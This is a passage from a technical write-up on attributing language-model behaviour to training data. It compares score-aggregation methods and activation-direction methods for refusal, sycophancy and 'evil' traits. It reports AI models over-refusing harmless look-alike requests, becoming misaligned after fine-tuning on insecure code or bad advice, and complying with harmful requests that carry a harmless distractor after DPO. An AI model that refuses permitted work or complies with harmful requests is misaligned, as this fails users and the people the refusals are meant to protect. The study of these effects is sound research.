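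Average scores over all training examples were still much higher for MMLU than for BBH, even though MMLU is less like the training data. Within IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, the questions' average scores spanned more than 0.0025, though no question in any benchmark averaged above 0.001. Completion length explains part of these differences. Among six of the seven benchmarks, those with longer completions had lower average scores (a correlation of −0.769), but across individual questions the correlation was only −0.083. The researchers suspect that averaging over tokens biases a gradient's direction as well as its magnitude.

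LESS-style selection scores each training example by its highest average score on any one benchmark, so it chose a disproportionate number of examples for MMLU. The extra examples didn't improve accuracy on MMLU, which was 64.7 with the selected 10% of the data and 64.9 with a random 10%.

BIDS replaces each score with its z-score within the column and then builds the training set one example at a time. At each step it compares every remaining example with the average of those already selected and adds the one with the largest advantage on any single validation question. The table gives the mean accuracy over the seven benchmarks for Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on 10% of the data.

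| Selection rule | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| BIDS | 46.0 |
| z-scores, then each example's maximum | 45.6 |
| Each example's maximum, without z-scores | 45.0 |
| Random | 44.9 |
| Sum over all validation questions | 44.6 |
| LESS-style maximum over benchmarks | 44.4 |

About two-thirds of BIDS's gain over random selection came from IFEval, where accuracy rose from 17.8 to 23.4. On the other benchmarks, the difference ranged from −0.2 to +1.2 points. With Mistral 7B at the same budget, BIDS scored 42.5, LESS-style selection 41.4, and random selection 41.0.

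These results are weaker evidence about averaged rankings than they may seem. Dai, Zhang and colleagues report differences in size between column averages. A high column average adds the same amount to every document's sum over prompts, so it cannot change the ranking. It does matter when taking a maximum, because a document then tends to get its score from whichever column is highest overall. The comparisons in the table test z-scores only together with a maximum. In those comparisons, the plain sum, which ranks documents exactly as the mean does, selected slightly worse training data than chance.

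In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Dmytro Vitel and Anshuman Chhabra compare averaging scores across validation examples and network layers with combining them by ranks or votes. They call it "compensation" when opposite scores cancel and "dominance" when a few large scores outweigh the others. They added wrong labels to the training sets of standard language-understanding tasks, removed the 30% of examples that each method scored as least helpful, and fine-tuned again with ten random seeds.

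With Mistral 7B, voting improved accuracy over averaging on most tasks for both TracIn's dot products and DataInf scores, which include an approximate curvature correction. It caused no statistically significant loss on any task with either score. Voting made the results worse for cosine scores. Cosines can't become very large, so this pattern suggests that voting helped mainly by reducing dominance. If compensation had been the main problem, voting should have improved the results for cosine scores too.

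Rank sums were slightly better than votes for DataInf on Llama-3.2 1B, but no method beat random removal on that model when scores were averaged. In a test with Qwen-2.5 1.5B, TracIn and DataInf removed the most mislabeled examples when each validation example gave its first choice between 10 and 50 votes, whereas cosine scores did best with more. Some of the improvement may not come from aggregation, because Vitel and Chhabra's ranking and voting methods also ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong.

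Both studies measure accuracy on tasks with correct answers rather than a disposition. A rule that finds mislabeled examples or builds a balanced training set may not find the documents whose removal would most change a refusal rate.

### Documents that score high for everything

The simplest correction for a document like F is to divide its score by the length of its gradient, as cosine similarity does. With the original query gradients, F's score falls from 3 to 0.07. A's score falls from 2 to 1, which ties it with B and D, whose scores stay at 1 because their gradients have length 1. A had ranked above them only because its gradient is twice as long.

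Dividing by gradient length discards some information about the effect of removing a document. If the first-order estimate holds, removing A would lower the average twice as much as removing B. A and B get the same normalized score because it measures how much of a document's effect on the parameters goes toward the behavior.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, derive a similar correction from an explicit counterfactual. Their method, relative influence, asks which document would change a prediction most if each could move the whole model by only a limited amount. Giving document $z$ extra weight $\varepsilon$ moves the parameters by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g_z$, where $g_z$ is the document's loss gradient. If that movement can have length at most $\delta$, then $|\varepsilon|$ can be at most $\delta/\lVert H^{-1}g_z\rVert$, and the largest possible change in the measurement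 is

$$\delta\,\frac{|\mathcal I_{\bar f}(z)|}{\lVert H^{-1}g_z\rVert}$$

Since $\delta$ is the same for all documents, one can rank them by the fraction. A second version limits the expected squared change in the loss on outputs drawn from the model itself, and gives

$$\frac{\mathcal I_{\bar f}(z)}{\sqrt{g_z^\top H^{-1}g_z}}$$

The quantity under the root is the document's influence on its own loss. Both versions let $\varepsilon$ differ between documents, whereas removal uses $\varepsilon=-1/N$ for all of them. The larger a document's gradient, the smaller the change in its weight.

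The two versions can rank documents differently. In the earlier two-parameter example, with curvature 8 and 1, document A scored 0.5 and document B scored 2. Limiting the parameter movement changes the scores to 2 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first. Limiting the change in loss changes them to 0.71 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks first. A ranks first in the parameter version because it changes the first parameter, where even a small movement greatly affects the loss on the rest of the training data. The loss version accounts for that effect, so it seems preferable for finding documents specific to one behavior. In Barshan and colleagues' image and text experiments, the two versions returned similar examples.

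Their results show how often a few outliers can top the lists. For each of 10,000 test images, they found the five most influential training images of a small network. Plain influence functions returned only 4,869 different images across all the lists, and the network gave those images' labels a mean probability of 0.51. Relative influence returned over 26,000, with a mean probability above 0.9. In a classifier that predicts the language of a surname, plain influence traced the prediction that "Vasyukov" is Russian to Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, while relative influence returned names such as "Gasyukov" and "Tsayukov".

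The more intuitive examples did not have the largest measured effects. For each of 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked training image and retrained a simple classifier. The loss on the test digit changed by 0.0106 with plain influence and by about 0.0085 with either relative version, a difference that may be due to chance given standard errors of around 0.0025. The change across the whole training set was about ten times as large with plain influence as with the relative versions, so someone who wants to reduce a behavior without disturbing the rest of the model might reasonably prefer the relative ranking.

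### Rescaling with the optimizer's statistics

Long gradients can also come from a small number of parameters that have large gradients on almost every text. Optimizers such as Adam and Adafactor keep a running estimate $V$ of each parameter's average squared gradient and divide by its square root when they update the model. TrackStar, the method Chang and colleagues introduced, reuses these estimates. For any text $z$, whether query or training document, it computes

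$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt V},\qquad \text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert}\cdot\frac{G(q)}{\lVert G(q)\rVert}$$

The division by $\sqrt V$ applies to each parameter separately, $P$ is a random projection to fewer dimensions, and $R$ approximates the remaining curvature. Dividing both gradients by $\sqrt V$ is equivalent to using a diagonal curvature matrix. Before the final division by length, the dot product is an approximate influence score that estimates the effect of removing the document. Dividing by length turns it into a relative score like the second version of RelatIF.

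If $V$ is fixed, optimizer rescaling only divides each parameter's gradient by a constant, so rescaling before or after averaging the queries gives the same mean. Bergson's documentation, however, says that rescaling is nonlinear and must come before averaging. Rescaling must come before the random projection, because the projected coordinates no longer correspond to individual parameters.

TrackStar's choice of $R$ also needs more care when attributing a disposition. Chang and colleagues found that many top documents merely resembled the template of their factual questions. They therefore built $R$ partly from the query gradients, with a weight of 90% or 99%, so that it shrinks the roughly 1,000 strongest directions the queries have in common. This removes the shared template and keeps what is specific to each fact. But when attributing a behavior rate, the queries should also have the disposition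 itself in common, so the same step could remove much of the signal. Building $R$ from the training gradients alone avoids this.

Chang and colleagues tested their rankings by training an 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on each of the ten highest-ranked documents for a fact and measuring the average change in the probability of the correct answer. When they searched 19.6 million single sentences, scaling gradients to unit length increased the average gain from 0.35% to 0.65%. When they searched 365 million web passages of up to 2,048 tokens, it increased the gain from 0.04% to 1.95%, and using the query-based $R$ increased it to 2.11%. Normalization probably mattered more for the passages because their lengths vary so much.

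This result is surprising because nothing in the test penalizes a document for changing the rest of the model. If long gradients meant large effects, plain dot products should have performed better. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalization removes noise from the scores. Adafactor also usually limits the size of a single update, which would reduce the advantage of a document with a long gradient. It's therefore unclear whether normalization would help as much in predicting the effect of removal.

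Normalized scores can still fail. For the model's wrong guess that "Présent" is in English, one of TrackStar's top documents was a web page that repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" with slight variations. Repetition makes a document's token gradients point the same way, so dividing by length doesn't lower its rank. A page that repeats "I can't help with that" could similarly rank high for refusal.

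### When a document's large gradient should stay

Bergson's documentation recommends dot products when the size of a gradient is informative, and cosines when sizes differ because of text length or the scale of the loss. Size is usually informative in a retraining test that removes whole documents, because a long document containing many refusals may matter more than a short one with a single refusal. Dividing by length hides this difference.

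Plain scores can fail in the opposite way when the model learns the same thing from many similar documents. By the end of training, the model predicts all of them well, so each has a small gradient even if the group matters a great deal. Hammoudeh and Lowd created such a case by adding 150 images of handwritten zeros, labeled as airplanes, to 10,000 images of frogs and airplanes. The classifier's answers on new handwritten digits were close to chance when it was trained without the zeros, but it classified every new zero as an airplane when they were included. No standard influence method consistently placed the zeros among the top five training images until the researchers scaled all gradients to unit length, after which every method did so.

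They also tested unit-length normalization on ordinary images by removing the highest-ranked training examples and retraining. At every fraction removed, using the normalized rankings raised the error on the chosen test image at least as much as using the plain ones, and both did better than random removal. A normalized score is in theory a worse estimate of one document's effect, but it may give a better ranking for removing a group. A fine-tuning set with hundreds of similar refusals could well resemble the zeros, but these experiments used small image classifiers and one test image at a time.

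Hammoudeh and Lowd also found that layers contribute unequally to the gradient. In one network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length on attacked images. Scaling each layer's gradient separately gave the best results in most of their removal tests.

In their grammar experiments, Dai, Zhou and colleagues combined averaging with the loss version of RelatIF, using EK-FAC for the curvature. Their retraining results support the combination but don't show how well plain averaging would have worked. They also matched the random baseline for length, which is especially important for unnormalized rankings. When scores sum over tokens, the top thousand documents may contain far more text than a random thousand, and removing them could change the behavior rate just because more training data is gone.

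## When an average hides opposite effects on different prompts

Rescaling changes how much each prompt counts but not the sign of a score, so opposite effects still offset each other in the average. Document C, with scores of 6, −6 and 0, had a mean of zero whether the query gradients were capped or scaled to unit length, even though removing C would make the model less likely to refuse the first prompt and more likely to refuse the second.

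The same problem affects documents whose mean score is not zero. The table compares three documents with a mean score of 1: one like A but with half the gradient, B, and one that combines C and D.

| Document | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| C and D combined | 6 | −6 | 3 | 1 | 5.10 |

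To first order, removing any of these lowers the average by the same amount. Removing the half-sized A lowers refusal a little on every prompt, and probably on new prompts too, because A acts through the parameter that all the prompts share. Removing B changes refusal only on the first prompt. Someone who removed the combined document to make the model refuse less would succeed on two prompts but make it refuse more on the second.

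Changing the mix of prompts also affects the three documents' means differently. If half of real use resembled prompt 2 and a quarter resembled each of the other two prompts, the means would be 1 for the half-sized A, 0.75 for B and −0.75 for the combined document.

The behavior rate can also change when many such documents are removed together, even if the mean effect is near zero. Suppose the model refuses each of two prompts with probability 0.1, and removing a group of documents lowers the log-odds of refusal by 2 on one prompt and raises them by 2 on the other. The first-order changes in probability cancel, but the actual probabilities become about 0.015 and 0.45, so the average rises from 0.10 to 0.23.

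### When one rate stands for one disposition

Let $S_{zi}$ be the score of document $z$ on prompt $i$. The simplest case is an attribution matrix in which every row has the same shape:

$$S_{zi}\approx a_z\,b_i\qquad\text{with every } b_i>0$$

Here $a_z$ is the document's strength and $b_i$ is the prompt's sensitivity. Any mean over prompts with positive weights then ranks the documents by $a_z$, so changing the mix of prompts doesn't change the ranking. The prompts measure one disposition, at least as far as the training data is concerned.

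If a second pattern is present, the matrix and its row means become

$$S_{zi}\approx a_z\,b_i+c_z\,d_i\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac1n\sum_i S_{zi}\approx a_z\,\bar b+c_z\,\bar d$$

When $d_i$ is positive on some prompts and negative on others, $\bar d$ can be close to zero. The second pattern then nearly disappears from the mean, even if documents differ strongly in $c_z$.

The questions about emergent misalignment may be close to the simple case, because Paulo and colleagues found that ranking training data with only one of their three question groups made filtering only slightly better on that group. Refusal is more likely to show two patterns.

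### Dangerous requests and harmless look-alikes

Consider a refusal rate pooled over equal numbers of dangerous requests and harmless requests that resemble them. The scores below are invented.

| Training document | Dangerous | Harmless | Pooled mean | Dangerous minus harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals with no clear reason | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Refusal of a dangerous request | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
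| Helpful answer to a look-alike | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Text explaining how the two differ | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Cake recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The explanatory text does the most to help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it has the same pooled mean as the recipe. With XSTest's mix of 200 harmful and 250 harmless questions, the explanatory text's mean would be −0.22, so it would appear to slightly discourage refusal.

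Neither document in the second and third rows sharply separates dangerous from harmless requests on its own, but together they score 1 on dangerous requests and −0.5 on harmless ones. Removing the document with the lowest pooled mean to get more refusals would delete the helpful answer and raise refusal twice as much on harmless requests as on dangerous ones.

Real refusal examples probably resemble the second row more than the fourth. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals of toxic requests. The two larger models then refused over 90% of toxic prompts, but also more than 20% of prompts that only looked toxic, and the two rates rose together during training. The researchers trace this to a strong interaction between the gradients for the two kinds of prompt. They measure the interaction with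 a norm, which can't be negative, so it shows that training on one kind strongly affects the other but not in which direction. The refusal rates are the evidence that both move in the same direction.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones with similar wording. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful request in a fine-tuning set while keeping the rest of the wording. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet became one about accessing it legally. A Llama 3 model with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests before fine-tuning and all of them after fine-tuning on the refusals alone. It still refused 71% when the fine-tuning data also included ordinary instructions, which had most of the weight in the loss.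 The rate fell to 45% with looser paraphrases, so the harmless wording itself seems to have become a cue for refusal.

The researchers then replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples based on the rewritten requests. The average refusal rate on five harmless benchmarks was 29% with these matched examples and 90% with the ordinary instructions. On three harmful benchmarks, the average share of requests not refused was 4.4% with the matched examples and 0.5% with the ordinary instructions. The matched examples greatly reduced needless refusals and slightly reduced necessary ones. The gain may be unusually large, because the model trained with ordinary instructions refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems, far more than Lu and colleagues' results with a similar mixture would suggest.

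*Safety for Whom?* also uses training prompts of this kind. They are harmless requests with alarming words or topics, and they cover 18 types, such as figurative language and historical discussion. A filter discards any prompt for which the target model did not produce a verified helpful answer.

The closest evidence for attribution comes from Habibi and colleagues. They estimated how one gradient step on each of 200 training pairs would change a simple predictor of refusal, then ranked the pairs. Two rankings based only on harmful prompts had a rank correlation of 0.86, though some of that agreement is automatic because one prompt set was a subsample of the other. When half of the prompts were harmless, the correlation with the harmful-only rankings was between 0.63 and 0.72.

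The predictor used 75 features, which are directions in the model's activations that each tend to respond to a particular kind of content. A single training pair often moved some features toward refusal and others toward compliance. For example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog moved the feature for violent scenes toward refusal, as one would expect, but also moved the feature for copyright permissions toward compliance.

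The precision and recall that Habibi and colleagues report imply that the original model refused 74 of 100 harmful prompts and 4 of 100 harmless ones. After fine-tuning on all 200 pairs, it refused 97 harmful prompts and 38 harmless ones. The pooled refusal rate rose from 39% to about 68%, but most of the increase was on harmless prompts. Fine-tuning without the pairs that human raters judged to have unintended effects led to 96 harmful and 28 harmless refusals. These results come from a single seed with no random-removal baseline, so they don't establish that the choice of pairs caused the drop in refusals of harmless prompts.

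### Checking rows for spread and sign

With the full attribution matrix, one can calculate each document's standard deviation across prompts, as in the first table of this section. A large value can mean either concentration or opposite effects. To distinguish them, divide the absolute value of the summed scores by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 for both the half-sized A and B, 0.2 for the combined document and 0 for C. A second quantity estimates how many prompts account for the effect:

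$$n_{\text{eff}}(z)=\frac{\big(\sum_i |S_{zi}|\big)^2}{\sum_i S_{zi}^2}$$

It equals 3 for the half-sized A, 1 for B and 2.8 for the combined document. Together, the two measures show that B's effect is concentrated and that the combined document's effects are broad but conflicting.

Counting positive and negative scores is simpler but unreliable when many scores are near zero. A document with a shared score of 0.5 and independent variation with a standard deviation of 1 scores below zero on about 31% of prompts, even though its effect on the underlying disposition is the same for all of them. One can check for sampling noise by splitting each prompt's responses into two halves, scoring each half separately and seeing whether the same prompts come out negative in both. This check won't detect errors in the curvature approximation, which affect both halves.

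Row statistics also can't show cancellation within a column. If a document makes blunt refusals to a prompt more likely and apologetic ones less likely, its score on that prompt may be zero. Zero is correct for the refusal rate but would mislead someone who cares about tone.

### Correlations between columns

The correlation between two columns shows whether documents that raise the behavior on one prompt also tend to raise it on the other. A strong negative correlation suggests opposite effects, while one near zero suggests that mostly different documents matter for each prompt, which is concentration rather than cancellation. If the covariance of the document gradients roughly equals the curvature matrix, the correlation is approximately the cosine between the two query gradients after curvature correction, and it can be estimated before any pass through the training data.

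Ruis and colleagues computed these correlations across 5 million pretraining documents. In their 7-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.32 between questions about the slope of a line and 0.06 between factual questions. In the 35-billion-parameter model, it was 0.16 between linear equations and 0.03 between factual questions. With so many documents, even tiny correlations are statistically significant, so their size is more informative than their p-values.

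The questions within each reasoning task also look alike, so the researchers wrote control questions with similar wording that required no reasoning. One states that the slope of a line is −22 and then asks for it. In the smaller model, this control question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the real slope questions. As a stricter test, Ruis and colleagues found the highest correlation between each type of question and any question of another type, then counted how many pairs within the type had a higher correlation.

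| Questions | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial features mostly explain the correlations between linear equations. Formatting contributes to the other correlations too. Two slope questions whose completions differed only in their numbers correlated at 0.89, while two with the same answer but different line breaks correlated at 0.55. The highest correlation between factual questions, 0.63, was between one about the symbol for gold and one about the larva of a housefly. Both answers were short and put the key word in quotation marks.

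Even weak correlations like these can matter in an average. If 40 factual questions had pairwise correlations of 0.03, the shared component would account for 55% of the variance in the documents' mean scores, by the formula used earlier for gradients. An average over many unrelated questions could therefore produce a stable ranking based largely on how the answers are written.

Some top-ranked documents had broad influence, while others had concentrated influence. A page of exercises on the order of arithmetic operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. A pest-control company's page about houseflies ranked sixth for the question about housefly larvae and was not in the top ten for any other query.

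These patterns may not carry over to another model. For 36 prompts that Ruis and colleagues gave to both models, the average correlation between the models' scores was 0.02. They think this suggests that the larger model relies on very different data from the smaller one, though errors specific to each model's approximation could also lower the correlation.

A correlation over all documents can also be misleading about the few that matter. Suppose a million documents have independent scores with a standard deviation of 1 on two prompts, and one more document scores 1,000 on both. That one document produces a correlation of 0.5. A hundred documents with strong opposite effects on the two prompts could also go unnoticed among a million whose effects mostly agree. It therefore helps to compute rank correlations too, and to look separately at documents with large scores on either prompt.

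### Finding groups or choosing them in advance

We can look for the patterns $b_i$ and $d_i$ directly by factoring the matrix, for example with a singular value decomposition. In the refusal example, one pattern would be positive on both kinds of prompt, and the other positive on dangerous requests and negative on harmless ones. Clustering instead groups prompts with similar columns. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to group a model's errors by the training data that influenced them.

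Factoring and clustering can both find divisions that nobody anticipated, but they may miss the ones of interest. Factoring favors patterns with large variance, so a few prompts with large gradients, or a difference in answer format, can take up the first factors. Several sets of factors can also fit the matrix equally well, so a factor that looks like caution may be a mixture of caution and brevity. Clusters can be similarly ambiguous, because a cluster of short answers may happen to contain most of the harmless prompts.

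Averages for groups chosen in advance are easier to interpret, and averaging within each group reduces noise, but they reveal only the divisions that someone thought to include. With many documents, large differences also often arise by chance. If each of two groups has 20 prompts and the scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, about 1,600 of a million documents with no real difference would still have group averages more than 1 apart. Documents selected for such a difference should be scored again on new prompts from the same groups. Groups found by clustering need the same check, because they will differ on the scores that defined them even if the division is mostly noise.

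### What a vote across tasks measures

*ICONS* scored 665,000 training examples for a vision-language model on ten tasks, averaging within each task. Each example got one vote for every task where it ranked in the top 20%, and the examples with the most votes formed the new training set.

The average score across all the examples was positive for one task, MME, and negative for two others, POPE and GQA. The researchers conclude that an example can help one task and be neutral or harmful for another. They also report that the examples selected for POPE and GQA overlap by 60.2%, while those for GQA and the English version of MMBench overlap by only 3.3%. Two random selections of 20% would share about a fifth of their examples, so the 3.3% overlap, taken at face value, suggests that the tasks favor opposing examples. But that figure may be unreliable, because the reported overlaps between the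 voted selection and the individual tasks' selections, from 3% to 24%, seem too low for a set built from those tasks' votes.

A model trained on examples selected by voting reached 98.6% of full-dataset performance. The figure was 96.4% when the researchers summed the scores across tasks, 96.8% with z-scores, 97.1% when they used each example's best rank on any task, and 95.8% with random selection. Across three runs, the standard deviation was 1.2 points for voting and 2.7 for random selection, so the differences among the other rules are hard to interpret. However, voting beat summing on nine of the ten tasks.

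The exception was LLaVA-W Bench, a test of open-ended answers, where voting scored lowest of all the aggregation rules. The preferred examples for this test were unlike those for the other tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that a majority vote may neglect unusual tasks. That would be a serious drawback when looking for a behavior that appears only in a small group of prompts.

Voting also hides opposite effects, because an example can gain votes but not lose them. An example in the top fifth for five tasks and at the very bottom for the other five gets five votes, the same as an example that is neutral for the other five. To account for harm, the method would have to subtract a point for each task where an example falls near the bottom.

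### Choosing a summary for the question

The mean is the right summary for estimating how a small change in the training data would alter the overall rate on a stated distribution of prompts, because opposite effects on different prompts also cancel in that rate. For example, a company that wants fewer refusals in total may not care which prompts they come from. A vote is better suited to finding training examples that many tasks favor.

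Looking at the worst-performing group rather than the average is appropriate when no group of prompts should do badly. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of group distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to minimize the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) instead selects training data to improve accuracy on the worst-performing group.

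Attribution can use a worst case in two ways, which give different rankings. The first is to attribute the rate of the group where the behavior is currently most common. The gradient of the highest group rate is the gradient for that group, so this again takes one influence computation, but the ranking can change abruptly once another group becomes the worst. The second is to rank each document by its lowest score on any group, which requires a separate score for each group. This finds documents that raise the behavior in every group and would rank the half-sized A above both B and the combined document.

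For refusal, separate rankings are usually better, because refusals should become more common on dangerous requests and less common on harmless ones. Separate rankings also show the trade-off between the two. In the invented example, removing the unexplained refusals would lower refusal equally on both kinds of request, and removing the refusal of a dangerous request would do more harm than good. Giving extra weight to the helpful answer would lower refusal twice as much on harmless requests as on dangerous ones. The explanatory text ties with a cake recipe in the pooled ranking, but giving it extra weight would improve both rates.

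## Measuring the disposition by a direction in the model's activations

All the rankings so far start from the probabilities that a model assigns to responses. One can also measure a trait from the model's activations, the long vectors of numbers that each layer produces for every token the model reads. Many traits seem to correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these vectors, so the activations on a flattering response should lie further along a "sycophancy" direction than those on a frank one. Such a behavior direction can replace the judge or the fixed completion in the measurement function.

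### The case against attributing single outputs

Matthew Kowal and colleagues, who proposed this method in *Concept Influence*, argue that attributing a single output favors training examples that resemble its wording. Their example is a response about revenge that recommends a black-market weapon and also mentions identity checks, privacy and speech laws. They grouped the training data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many components, each tending to respond to one kind of content. The most influential groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences when they used ordinary influence functions, but historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime when they used a direction for "evil".

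This is a fair objection to attributing one response, as the passage on Anglican bishops showed, but it is weaker for an average over many prompts. Judging whether a direction still helps with such an average requires knowing how the method works and what its developers compared it with.

### From a direction to an influence score

Let $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ for a prompt and response $x$, and let $v$ be the behavior direction. The projection $v^\top a_\ell(x;\theta)$ measures how far the activations lie along $v$. Its average over $n$ test responses is a measurement function like any other:

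$$\bar f_v(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}v^\top a_\ell(x_i;\theta)\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \mathcal I_v(z)=-\,\nabla_\theta\bar f_v(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(z,\theta)$$

A positive score means that giving document $z$ more weight moves the activations further along $v$.

The projection is still a stand-in for the behavior rate. Layers after $\ell$ cannot affect it, so its gradient is zero for all their parameters. Because EK-FAC treats layers as independent, it then gives a document no credit for changing how later layers turn the same activations into words.

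### What each simplification drops

Kowal and colleagues show that two faster methods are rough approximations of this score. Take one test response $x$. By the chain rule, its query gradient is $J_x^\top v$, where $J_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters. Over the same layers, the document's gradient is $J_z^\top g_z$, where $g_z$ is the gradient of its loss with respect to the activations. Replacing the curvature matrix with the identity gives

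$$\mathcal I_v(z)\approx-\,v^\top J_xJ_z^\top g_z=-\,v^\top M g_z$$

This step ignores the resistance of the other training documents. The matrix $M$ describes how a change learned from the document carries over to the test response. For example, in a single linear layer with inputs $h$, $M$ is the identity matrix multiplied by $h_x\cdot h_z$, so the document has little effect on test responses whose inputs are unrelated to the document's.

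The next step sets $M$ to the identity, which leaves $-v^\top g_z$. This assumes that what the model learns from each document carries over fully to every prompt, and the formula no longer includes the test prompts.

The vector $-g_z$ is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more likely. Kowal and colleagues replace it with a difference between two sets of activations, one for the training response $y_z$ and one for the response $\hat y_z$ that the model itself gives to the same prompt $p_z$:

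$$v^\top\big[a_\ell(p_z,y_z)-a_\ell(p_z,\hat y_z)\big]$$

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced this score, called projection difference, together with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. At the network's final layer, a similar relation holds exactly for each token: $-g_z$ is the correct token's output vector minus the average output vector under the model's own probabilities. At earlier layers, the substitution is a heuristic. It drops the loss gradient, so the score needs no backward pass.

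The simplest method also leaves out the model's own response and takes the dot product $v^\top a_\ell(p_z,y_z)$, so it doesn't account for what the model already does. Suppose one training response projects to 5 and the model's own response to that prompt also projects to 5, while a second training response projects to 3 and the model's own projects to −1. The dot product ranks the first training response higher, although the model has little to learn from it. Projection difference scores them 0 and 4, which ranks the second higher.

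On 1,000 training examples, ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds and the full influence score for a direction took 1,170, excluding the time to estimate the inverse curvature. Projection difference took 142 seconds, mostly to generate the model's own responses, and the dot product took 57. Using a direction therefore saves time only when the method also avoids computing training gradients. At these rates, a million examples would take about 13 days with influence functions and 16 hours with the dot product.

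The faster scores also work on the model before fine-tuning, so developers can screen a dataset without training on it. *STRIDE* (2026) likewise avoids parameter gradients, but it models how training on different subsets of the data shifts the activations and infers each example's contribution from those shifts.

### Removal experiments on half-harmful data

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and grade-school math with mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They ranked the examples by their estimated contribution to an "evil" trait, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, retrained, and had a language model score the new model's responses from 0 to 100.

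The full influence score for the direction worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on everything. For insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had an "evil" score of about 1, while the model trained on the selected subset scored about 10.

The faster methods beat influence functions when the training data resembled the evaluation questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On the mathematics data, the dot product sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. This is predictable, because a wrong answer to a word problem may not look evil, even if training on many such answers makes a model behave badly. For sycophancy, projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. The researchers suggest that subtracting the model's own responses helped because the model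 was already somewhat sycophantic.

The dot product did best on OpenAssistant, a more realistic dataset of conversations written by people, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on just the 5% that the dot product ranked safest also gave 67 on the test, but an "evil" score of only 0.8.

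The half-harmful datasets are an easier test, because a method can do well just by separating harmful examples from harmless ones. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, a general harmfulness classifier that used no information about the trained model changed the misalignment rate about as much as EK-FAC did.

A bigger problem is the influence-function baseline. Kowal and colleagues averaged the gradients of only the five sampled responses that the judge rated most evil, and saw little difference when they used only the top one. Five responses are far fewer than a broad prompt set would provide. If the cosine between query gradients were 0.1, then by the earlier formula the shared component would make up 36% of the mean gradient's squared length for five responses, compared with 83% for Paulo and colleagues' 44 questions.

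The baseline also used only evil responses, so its gradient included whatever they had in common with harmless ones, whereas the direction comes from subtracting the activations for one kind of response from those for another. The direction also draws on far more data. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes the recipe for persona vectors, in which a language model writes five pairs of opposing system prompts and forty questions, twenty of which are used to build the direction. Sampling ten responses to each pairing of system prompt and question gives 2,000 responses, and a judge then discards those that don't match their system prompt.

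The experiments therefore compare a direction built by contrasting up to 2,000 responses with an average over five responses that uses no contrast. The direction's advantage could come from the contrast or the larger sample rather than from using activations. Paulo and colleagues' average contrasts good and bad responses, and removing the documents it ranked highest lowered misalignment more than removing random ones. So a contrasted average over outputs can work, but nobody appears to have compared one with a direction on these four datasets.

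### A side effect of preference training

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because it used the same prompts for the gradient method and the direction. It studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers used direct preference optimization (DPO) after ordinary fine-tuning. DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. The dataset has 378,341 pairs.

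After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests if they came with a harmless formatting instruction, called a distractor. For example, it always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the request included "(no more than 50 words)". The effect was much smaller on average. On 120 prompts of this form taken from real conversations, with 100 responses each, 7.63% of responses were harmful, up from near zero before DPO.

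Xiao and Aranguri built the direction from 150 other prompts that elicited the same behavior. For each prompt, they took a harmful response from the DPO model and a harmless one from the earlier model. They ran both responses through the earlier model and subtracted the harmless response's average activations from the harmful one's. The behavior direction is the mean of the 150 differences. They then computed the same kind of difference for each training pair, subtracting the rejected response's average activations from the accepted one's, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the behavior direction.

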